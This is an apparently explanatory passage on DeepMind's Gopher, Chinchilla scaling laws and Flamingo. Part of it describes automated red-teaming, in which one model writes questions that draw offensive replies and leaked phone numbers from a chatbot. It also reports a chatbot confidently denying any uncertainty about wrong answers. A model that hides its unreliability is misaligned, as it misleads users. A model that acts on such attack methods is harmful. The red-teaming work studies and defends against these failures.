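In one conversation in the paper, a user asked the chatbot to say confidently who had won the women's US Open in 2021, and it named Naomi Osaka instead of Emma Raducanu. The chatbot also said that South America had no French-speaking countries, which the researchers count as an error because of French Guiana, and that e^(iπ) + 1 was 2, when it is 0. The user then asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers, and it said it had none.

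The first mistake was about a tournament held in 2021. DeepMind finished gathering the training data in 2020, so the data could not have included the winner, and the right answer was to say so. The second answer is defensible, because French Guiana is part of France and not a country. Only the third mistake is a clear failure on something the model could have learned.

The claim to have no uncertainty is more worrying because Gopher's probabilities did contain useful information about its reliability. On MMLU they were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The chatbot's replies left this information out, so a user who saw only the text would get correct and invented answers in the same assured tone and would have to check both.

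### The research published alongside Gopher

DeepMind released three papers on 8 December 2021, covering Gopher, the risks of language models and a more efficient model design. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented them as parts of one programme.

RETRO, the more efficient design, looks up relevant passages in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens as it generates text, so it needs to store less knowledge in its weights. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* that it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

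*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas by how the harm comes about.

| Area | How the harm arises | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups |
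| Information hazards | The model's output contains private or dangerous information | Leaking private information; inferring it correctly; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information a high probability | Misleading people; causing material harm, for example through bad medical advice; leading users to act unethically or illegally |
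| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm on purpose | Cheaper disinformation; fraud; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users deal with the model through conversation | Trusting it too much because it seems human; giving away private information; stereotypes about gender or ethnicity in the design of assistants |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

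Weidinger and colleagues mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They leave out superintelligence, any risk that depends on abilities they thought were several years away, and models that combine language with images, as Flamingo would do four months later. They do not weigh the risks against the benefits, so their list cannot settle whether a developer should release a model. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the list as the starting point for a broader classification.

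The tests of Gopher look narrow compared with this list. The work on toxicity, bias and dialect falls in the first area, and the fact-checking and TruthfulQA scores relate to the third. Rae and colleagues did not measure how much Gopher would help a fraudster or a propagandist, although deliberate misuse is the danger that withholding a model does most to prevent. The list is also awkward for DeepMind's policy, because it includes limits on access as one way to reduce risks, while unequal access is itself listed as a harm.

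Two months later DeepMind published a method for finding a chatbot's failures automatically. Developers usually pay people to write adversarial questions, which is slow and limits how many they can try. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher instead. One copy of the model wrote questions, the chatbot version answered them, and the team fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same family to check the answers for offensive language.

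The simplest version of the method prompted Gopher only for a list of questions to ask someone. Gopher produced half a million, and the checker marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive, so the chatbot could give offensive replies even without provocation.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for every offensive reply it drew out. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This repetition was a drawback because developers need varied questions to find many kinds of failure. With other prompts, Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot repeated passages from its training data and gave out real people's phone numbers as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made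 others more likely.

The method finds only failures that the checker recognises, so the count will be too low if the checker misses a type of insult. A biased question-writer may also never produce questions on some subjects. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside human testers. Real users would have asked different questions, so the 3.7% does not predict how often they would have received an offensive reply.

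These failures came from a chatbot whose only safeguard was a written prompt. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) later compared that approach with others in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Harmful output became harder to elicit with increasing model size in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not in those that relied on a prompt.

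## Chinchilla: how to divide compute between model size and data

DeepMind could train Gopher only once, so it had to choose the model's size before it started. Hoffmann and colleagues later worked out that Gopher was about four times too large for the computing power used to train it, and they trained Chinchilla to test this conclusion.

### The problem and the earlier answer

Researchers score a language model's predictions with a number called the loss. At each point in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values, and lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the right token.

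Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of text. A model that is too small cannot capture all the patterns in its training text, and one that is too large does not get enough text to set its parameters well. The best choice is somewhere in between:

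choose N and D to minimise the loss L(N, D), given that 6 × N × D = C

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study mostly by OpenAI researchers, gave an answer that shaped GPT-3 and several later models. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted power laws to the results:

best N ∝ C^0.73 and best D ∝ C^0.27

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues as saying that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice. Within two years the largest dense language models tripled in size, from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, while most training runs stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

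The rule was a long extrapolation, since the largest model behind it was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### Why the earlier rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues' rule favoured large models partly because of how they had set the learning rate, the size of each correction during training. Developers usually lower the rate gradually, and a model does better once it has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their runs. They estimated the result of a shorter run from the loss partway through a long one, when the rate was still high. A short run with its own schedule would have done better, so training on less text looked worse than it is. In tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, a schedule more than 25% longer than the training run clearly hurt the result.

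This explanation is mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the older result, then changed one part of the method at a time to see how each change affected the exponent for model size.

| Step | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.84 |
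| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and other settings for each size, with no fall in the rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their main result for the amount of text processed per training step. DeepMind thought it was essential to match the learning-rate schedule to each run, but doing so moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final change brought the exponent to 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

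The learning-rate schedule did distort the earlier study's results, but the problem was the warm-up at the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for the smallest models was at least as long as the best training run. These models needed extra text to get through it. The study therefore overestimated the best amount of text at small compute budgets and underestimated how quickly that amount should grow with the budget. As a result, it overestimated how quickly model size should grow.

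Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the difference to how the earlier study counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took a formula fitted to the Chinchilla runs, removed the embeddings from the count and restricted it to the model sizes in the earlier study. The exponent was then between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the earlier study's 0.73.

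Researchers still disagree about how much each mistake mattered. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters and found little difference between them, while tuning mattered far more. They could not find a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. But Porian and colleagues, and Pearce and Song, used different methods and both arrived at DeepMind's exponents. Their agreement supports the Chinchilla rule better than DeepMind's own account of the disagreement does.

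### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models they analyzed had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million. They used three methods to estimate the best split from these runs.

The training-curve method used models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. DeepMind trained each size four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and matched the learning-rate schedule to each length. Each run gave a curve of loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute C, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size N and the number of tokens D it had used. Fitting power laws to these values gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

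For the equal-compute method, the researchers set nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within each budget they trained models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. A plot of final loss against model size forms a valley, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. The nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data. Repeating the method gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 with only C4 web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 with only code, so the result does not depend on DeepMind's particular mixture of text.

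This method has critics too. *Ambiguous Fits*, a later study of how researchers estimate scaling laws, cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in these parabola fits.

The third method fits a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The size term, A / N^α, is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B / D^β, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. DeepMind chose the values of the five constants that best fit the measured losses.

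The best split follows from the formula with some calculus. Replacing D with C / 6N leaves N as the only unknown, and setting the derivative to zero gives:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The left side measures how much a slightly larger model would help, and the right side measures how much the matching cut in data would hurt. When the two are equal, no small change improves the result. Solving for N gives exponents of β / (α + β) for model size and α / (α + β) for data. With unrounded constants, DeepMind got 0.46 and 0.54.

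| Method | Model size grows as | Data grows as | Tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Equal compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 4.1 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | not given |

If model size and training data both grow with the square root of compute, a developer with ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times larger, and the ratio between them stays the same. Projections from the training-curve method give a ratio of 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size, which is the source of the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

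The three methods give similar exponents, and Hoffmann and colleagues present them as agreeing. But the last column of the table shows that the formula gives about 61 tokens per parameter at this size, nearly three times as many as the training curves give. The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because the formula uses the same runs as the other two methods.

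DeepMind also compared the two methods directly on a small scale. For 10²¹ operations, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the older rule and about 2.9 billion under the training-curve method. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with similar amounts of compute, divided very differently between model size and data. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6ND puts Chinchilla's compute 17% higher, but that gap is within the uncertainty of the count. For Gopher, the approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while a more careful count by Hoffmann and colleagues gave 6.3 × 10²³.

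The constants in the appendix of the Chinchilla paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They give the following losses, with each figure rounded separately.

| Part of the loss | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 0 |
| Size term, 406.4 / N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 | +0.031 |
| Data term, 410.7 / D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 | −0.088 |
| Total | 1.993 | 1.937 | −0.057 |

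Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowers it by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 makes the typical probability of the right token about 6% higher. Most of Gopher's parameters did little to reduce its loss, because a larger model can reduce only the size term, and Gopher's data term was nearly five times as large.

The balance condition shows the same thing. For Gopher, α times the size term is 0.018 and β times the data term is 0.070, so a smaller model trained on more text would clearly have been better. For Chinchilla the two numbers are closer, at 0.028 and 0.046, but still unequal, so by this formula even Chinchilla was too large. The formula put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, while the training-curve method put it at 67 billion. DeepMind chose 70 billion, at the top of the range, for reasons of data and computing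 efficiency.

### The test at full size

On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, Chinchilla scored 67.6% (67.5% in the paper's abstract) and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It scored above 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law. Its average beat the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023, more than a year early.

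Other tests showed similar or larger gains.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions, with ten examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Winogender, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 71.4% | 78.3% |

Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which is more than seven times its size, on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both.

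Chinchilla was less impressive in mathematics. It scored 31.9% on high-school questions, against Gopher's 23.7%, but random guessing gives 25%. Part of the small gain over Gopher may come from a change in the vocabulary, which DeepMind found particularly helpful for representing mathematics and chemistry.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but the text it generated without a prompt was about as toxic. Most of both models' unprompted text was harmless. On Winogender, Chinchilla's accuracy was higher than Gopher's by more than eight percentage points for female and neutral pronouns but by only about three for male ones.

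Because Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, it takes much less compute and memory to run. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, which is 140 billion operations for Chinchilla and 560 billion for Gopher. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes and Gopher's take up 560. Fine-tuning also takes less compute and memory. Anyone who builds a model by the Chinchilla rule gets these savings without needing DeepMind's weights.

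Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher comes from better training methods, so the comparison does not test the rule alone. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a newer version of the algorithm it had used for Gopher. It also kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters, a technique it had learned too late to use for Gopher. On a model with 680 million parameters, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss.

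Test questions in the training data could also have raised Chinchilla's scores. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that four times as much training data is more likely to include the test texts, so they give less weight to scores for predicting text and more to tests such as MMLU. But DeepMind had not removed documents resembling MMLU questions from Gopher's training data, and Chinchilla trained on more of the same collection. Even so, leakage is unlikely to explain such large gains across so many kinds of test.

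The main limit the paper acknowledges is that Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable large runs, and DeepMind trained nothing in between. Two runs are not enough to locate the best ratio. Comparing them shows that 20 tokens per parameter is much better than the one token per parameter used for Gopher, but not that it is better than 10 or 40. The largest budget in the equal-compute method was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's, so the exact ratio depends on a long extrapolation here too.

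Hoffmann and colleagues note two other limitations. They assumed that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but at high budgets it grew a little more slowly than that, so they may still have overestimated the best size for large models. They also studied only runs that made less than one pass through the data. Chinchilla's training was slightly outside this range, since it went through the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times.

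### The 2024 replication

The fitted formula became the most widely useful of the three methods because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, not just the best one. In April 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the formula.

DeepMind's paper shows the losses of its training runs only as coloured dots in a chart, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had to recover the numbers from the image. They converted the chart to a format that stores the position and colour of every dot. The positions gave each model's size and training compute, and the colours gave its loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01, and one axis had no tick marks. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five outliers trained on very little text, leaving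 240.

They then fitted the same formula to the recovered data and found three problems with the published version. It matched the data poorly. It also disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods, because it implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of 20. Its margin of error was also far too small. DeepMind had reported that the exponent for model size was between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

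After the first version of the replication came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the cause. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all its runs instead of adding them up. The fitting software improves the constants step by step and stops when the improvements become very small. Averaging over hundreds of runs made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. The same mistake explains the narrow margin of error. DeepMind had estimated it by repeating the fit on different samples of the data, but the constants barely moved from their starting values each time, so the results were all similar.

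The paper prints β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849 in its source files. With 100 billion training tokens, this rounding makes the formula's data term about 13% too large.

The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The exponent for model size becomes 0.51, and the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The new constants give a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132 for Gopher, and 0.082 and 0.075 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but by 0.026, less than half the gain with the printed constants. Both sides of the balance condition are now about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the corrected formula puts it almost exactly at the best split.

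The replication thus supports DeepMind's design of Chinchilla, though it corrects the published formula. It also shows that the rule is imprecise, since Besiroglu and colleagues found that for a training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

The error went uncorrected for two years, and other researchers used the faulty constants in their own calculations. A table of the losses would have made the error much easier to find. DeepMind could have published one without letting anyone run Chinchilla, so omitting it harmed science with no obvious benefit for safety.

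Another discrepancy, in the listed model sizes, turned out to be harmless. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models DeepMind lists, using a standard formula and the published dimensions. None of the results matched the listed sizes, and the largest difference was 15.2%. But when they repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They also introduced errors on purpose, and found that multiplying every size by the same number changed the ratio equally for all compute budgets, while adding a fixed amount to every size made the ratio rise or fall with compute. The second kind of error resembles the one Pearce and Song found in the older study, where leaving out the embeddings distorted the sizes of small models much more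 than those of large ones.

### Why developers now train far past the rule

The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores the compute used to run the model afterwards. Training takes about 6N operations per token and running the model takes about 2N, where N is the number of parameters. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens, and a popular model can process billions of tokens or more a day.

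Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the problem. They start from the loss that a developer wants to reach and minimise the total compute over the model's lifetime:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A smaller model needs more training to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute each time it is used. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead cuts the total compute by 17%. The exact saving is uncertain because the calculation uses DeepMind's faulty constants.

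The strategy works only if small models keep improving with so much text. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, although only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The gains became smaller than a formula fitted to shorter runs would predict, so developers who use such a formula to plan long runs will overestimate the benefit of the extra text.

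Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the sizes and training data of 257 models. Among those with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or 94 times the Chinchilla ratio.

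By the 6ND approximation, training this Llama model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.02 for a model of its size and training length, 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's 1.97, but such a model takes about a ninth as much compute to run. The formula's constants describe DeepMind's data and model design, so this calculation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict how good Llama 3 is.

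Another reason to make a model small is that it can try a problem more times with the same compute. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a problem 60% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model solves it 20% of the time. The small model can make ten attempts with the compute the large one uses for a single attempt, and the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included this effect in a scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They found that, for a fixed amount of compute per question, developers should train much smaller models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models they trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style ones, but all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. The advantage also depends on being able to recognise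 the right answer among the attempts, as with computer code that can be tested.

Researchers have also revised the formula itself. DeepMind's version adds a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited data. Huang and colleagues found that its error was about three times as large as that of a version in which the bigger penalty makes up most of the total, so that the loss depends mainly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or text. *Skaling* (2026) compared a formula of this kind with DeepMind's on several sets of training runs and found that the newer formula usually gave better predictions for models larger than those used in the fit.

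High-quality text is now scarce enough that developers often train on the same text several times, which the Chinchilla experiments did not cover. Each repeat improves the model less than the one before. For a model with 134 million parameters, Huang and colleagues estimate that training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.0 to 3.9 times as much text, all of it new.

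## Flamingo: adding sight to a frozen language model

Flamingo extends Chinchilla, a text-only language model, to accept images as well. Alayrac and colleagues wanted a model that could learn a new visual task from a few examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 could with text tasks. Most vision systems of the time needed thousands of labelled images and further training for each new task.

### One picture's path through the model

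Suppose a user gives Flamingo a photograph of three zebras followed by "Output:", the cue DeepMind used for captions. Software scales the photograph to fit a 320-by-320-pixel square. A vision network with 435 million parameters then turns the pixels into a grid of features, where each cell holds a list of numbers describing part of the picture.

DeepMind had already trained this network on images with captions, using a contrastive method. A second network turned each caption into numbers, and training made matching images and captions more similar and mismatched ones less similar. If s(i, j) is the similarity between caption i and image j, the loss for caption i is:

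loss = −log [ exp(β × s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(β × s(i, j)) ]

The sum runs over all 16,384 images in a training batch, and β is an adjustable number. The loss is low when a caption is much closer to its own image than to the others. A second formula compares each image with all the captions in the same way. A network trained this way can choose the best label from a list, but it can't write a description, so Flamingo uses Chinchilla to generate text.

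The Perceiver Resampler, a small Transformer with 194 million parameters, then compresses the grid. It has 64 learned lists of numbers, called queries. Each query determines the weights for an average of the contents of all the grid's cells, an operation called attention. After six layers, the photograph has become 64 visual tokens, each a list of numbers. A video also becomes 64 tokens, even though DeepMind used 30 frames of each one in its tests, so the later layers need no more computation for a video than for a photograph.

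Chinchilla processes text in 80 layers. DeepMind inserted 12 new blocks among them, one before every seventh layer, starting with the first. In these blocks the text looks up information in the visual tokens, which is called cross-attention, and the block adds the result to the numbers that represent the text:

new text values = old text values + tanh(α) × (information from the picture)

The factor tanh(α) is a gate with a value between −1 and 1, and α is a number that training adjusts separately for each new layer. DeepMind started every α at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the new layers add nothing at first and the model's predictions are exactly Chinchilla's. Without the gate, the new layers' random starting weights would feed noise into a language model that already works. Training then opens the gates as far as the picture helps to predict the text. In the smallest Flamingo, the gates moved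 away from zero quickly at every depth.

Chinchilla's last layer then predicts the next token as usual, and "three" and "zebras" should now be likely. The probability of a text is still a product of predictions, but each one also depends on the pictures that come before it:

P(text | pictures) = P(y₁ | pictures before y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁, pictures before y₂) × …

If a prompt contains several pictures, each text token attends directly only to the most recent picture before it. Information from earlier pictures reaches the token through the text in between. This arrangement let Flamingo use prompts with 32 pictures, although its training sequences had at most five.

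Training changed only the weights of the resampler and the new blocks, about 10 billion of the 80 billion parameters, and left the vision network and Chinchilla frozen. Freezing saves computing time and prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns new ones. Captions are shorter and simpler than the books and articles Chinchilla had learned from, so training its weights on captions could have damaged its knowledge.

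### Training data from the web

DeepMind trained Flamingo on four collections. The weight in the table is the factor by which the team multiplied each collection's loss.

| Collection | Contents | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| M3W | 43 million web pages with 185 million images among the text | 1.0 |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion images with the short descriptions that websites attach to them | 0.2 |
| LTIP | 312 million images with longer descriptions | 0.2 |
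| VTP | 27 million video clips, about 22 seconds long on average, with descriptions | 0.03 |

People had written all of these descriptions for purposes other than machine learning. DeepMind took LTIP and VTP from fewer than ten websites with unusually good descriptions, and this quality partly made up for size. A small vision network trained only on LTIP recognised 40.8% of the objects in ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, while one trained only on ALIGN, a dataset almost six times as large, recognised 35.2%.

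The web pages have the highest weight because they resemble few-shot prompts, with pictures and related text alternating. But a page doesn't indicate which text belongs to which picture. "This is my dog!" could appear above or below its photograph. For each page, DeepMind chose at random whether to link text to the picture before it or the one after it, so many of the links were wrong. Choosing at random still worked slightly better than always choosing the same side.

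The team was more careful about leaked test questions than it had been with MMLU. It removed images from ALIGN and LTIP that were near-copies of images in six benchmarks. It did not clean M3W in the same way, but a search of M3W's 185 million images found only 125 exact duplicates of images in those benchmarks.

### Results on 16 benchmarks

The 16 benchmarks cover captioning, answering questions about images and videos, conversing about pictures, and detecting hateful memes. Only ten of them had published scores from other researchers' systems that used few or no examples, and Flamingo beat all of those scores.

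Flamingo also beat the best fine-tuned systems on six benchmarks, with only 32 examples in its prompt. On OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge as well as the picture, it scored 57.8%, against 54.4% for a system fine-tuned on 10,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score with few or no examples | Flamingo, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system | Examples used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
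| OKVQA, questions needing outside knowledge | 43.3 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| iVQA, questions about videos | 12.2 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| Flickr30K, captions | none | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 38.2 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
| COCO, captions | 32.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |
| TextVQA, reading text in images | none | 37.9 | 54.7 | 20,000 |

The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote for the same picture, and can exceed 100.

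All six of Flamingo's wins came on benchmarks where the specialised system had trained on 46,000 examples or fewer. The specialised system won every time it had more than 100,000. Flamingo was therefore most useful for tasks with little labelled data, which is what DeepMind built it for. Two of the six wins, on OKVQA and the video test MSVDQA, were among the five benchmarks that the team used to choose the design, so those scores may slightly overstate Flamingo's ability. Flamingo set records on five more benchmarks after DeepMind fine-tuned it.

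A few examples sometimes improved Flamingo's results considerably. On the hateful memes test, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 46.4% without example memes, 68.6% with four and 70.0% with 32. Gains generally levelled off beyond 32 examples. Alayrac and colleagues suggest that the examples may mostly show the model which task the user wants rather than teach it a new skill.

Flamingo was weaker at plain classification. On ImageNet it reached 77.3% at best, even when software picked the most relevant examples out of 5,000. Its own vision network scored 77.9% without any examples, and the best contrastive system scored 85.7%.

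### Which parts of the design mattered

DeepMind tested the design with ablations, changing one part at a time and retraining the model. It used the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo, a shorter training run and four examples per prompt. The overall score is the average of the results on five benchmarks, each expressed as a percentage of the best fine-tuned system's result.

| Change | Overall score |
|---|---|
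| None | 70.7 |
| Leave out the web pages | 53.4 |
| Leave out the image-text pairs | 60.9 |
| Leave out the video clips | 67.3 |
| Train the language model from scratch | 57.8 |
| Start from the trained language model but don't freeze it | 62.7 |
| Unfreeze it and keep training it on MassiveText too | 68.6 |
| Remove the gate | 66.5 |
| Let text attend to all earlier pictures directly | 63.5 |

Removing the web pages from the training data lowered scores the most, and it affected captioning far more than question answering. The COCO caption score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while the VQAv2 score fell from 55.8 to 52.7. Without the pages, no training sequence contained more than one picture, so a prompt with several would have been unfamiliar to the model.

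The unfrozen language model's results are consistent with forgetting. Its OKVQA score dropped from 42.1 to 33.7, but its video captions did not get worse. It had lost knowledge but could still describe videos. Continuing to train it on MassiveText, Chinchilla's original training data, repaired most of the loss but took far more computation.

One comparison shows roughly how much DeepMind's private data helped. A version of Flamingo that used a public vision network, and a public set of 400 million image-text pairs instead of DeepMind's own data, scored 54.7 overall. Adding DeepMind's web pages and video clips raised the score to 64.9, so an outsider who followed the paper would have needed a similar collection of web pages to get similar results.

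These are single runs of a small model, and later work has qualified the case for freezing. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) compared Flamingo's cross-attention with a simpler design that puts the visual tokens directly into the text. The team works at Hugging Face, which had earlier made an open copy of Flamingo called IDEFICS. With the vision encoder and language model both frozen, cross-attention scored higher, 66.7 to 60.3, though it also had more trainable parameters. When the team trained small additions to the frozen weights, the simpler design scored higher, 69.5 to 67.3. The study gave more support to the resampler, as 64 visual tokens worked just as well as 128.

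Most leading models now use the simpler design, according to *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025). But each picture adds to the computation and memory it needs, because the picture's tokens stay in the text. In the paper's test imitating live video captioning, a cross-attention model handled 6.8 frames a second, compared with 1.2 for the simpler design, and used about a fifth as much memory. DeepMind's later models also moved away from freezing the language model. Their visual encoding drew on Flamingo, according to *Gemini* (2023), but Google trained them on images and text together from the beginning.

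### Hallucination

Flamingo inherits Chinchilla's faults, including offensive text, stereotypes and leaks of private information, and adding pictures introduces new errors. Alayrac and colleagues show Flamingo giving answers that are likely given the question alone but wrong for the picture. A user can provoke this by asking about something that isn't there. More often, the model guesses when the picture doesn't contain the answer. The researchers suspect that the patterns Chinchilla learned from text, which usually help, are partly responsible.

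Later models still have this weakness. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The model may answer "volleyball" because the sentence makes that word likely. The researchers asked four models simpler questions about pictures where they had made this kind of mistake. The models recognised the right activity in 64% to 93% of cases, but correctly denied the false statement, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the text can override what a model has correctly recognised. Part of the gap could come from a general tendency to answer "yes", which was the right answer only to the first kind of question.

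Much larger models can even describe pictures they were never given. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures. Flamingo's scores may also include answers it could have guessed from the wording, so they are an uncertain measure of how well it sees.

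### Bias, toxicity and misuse

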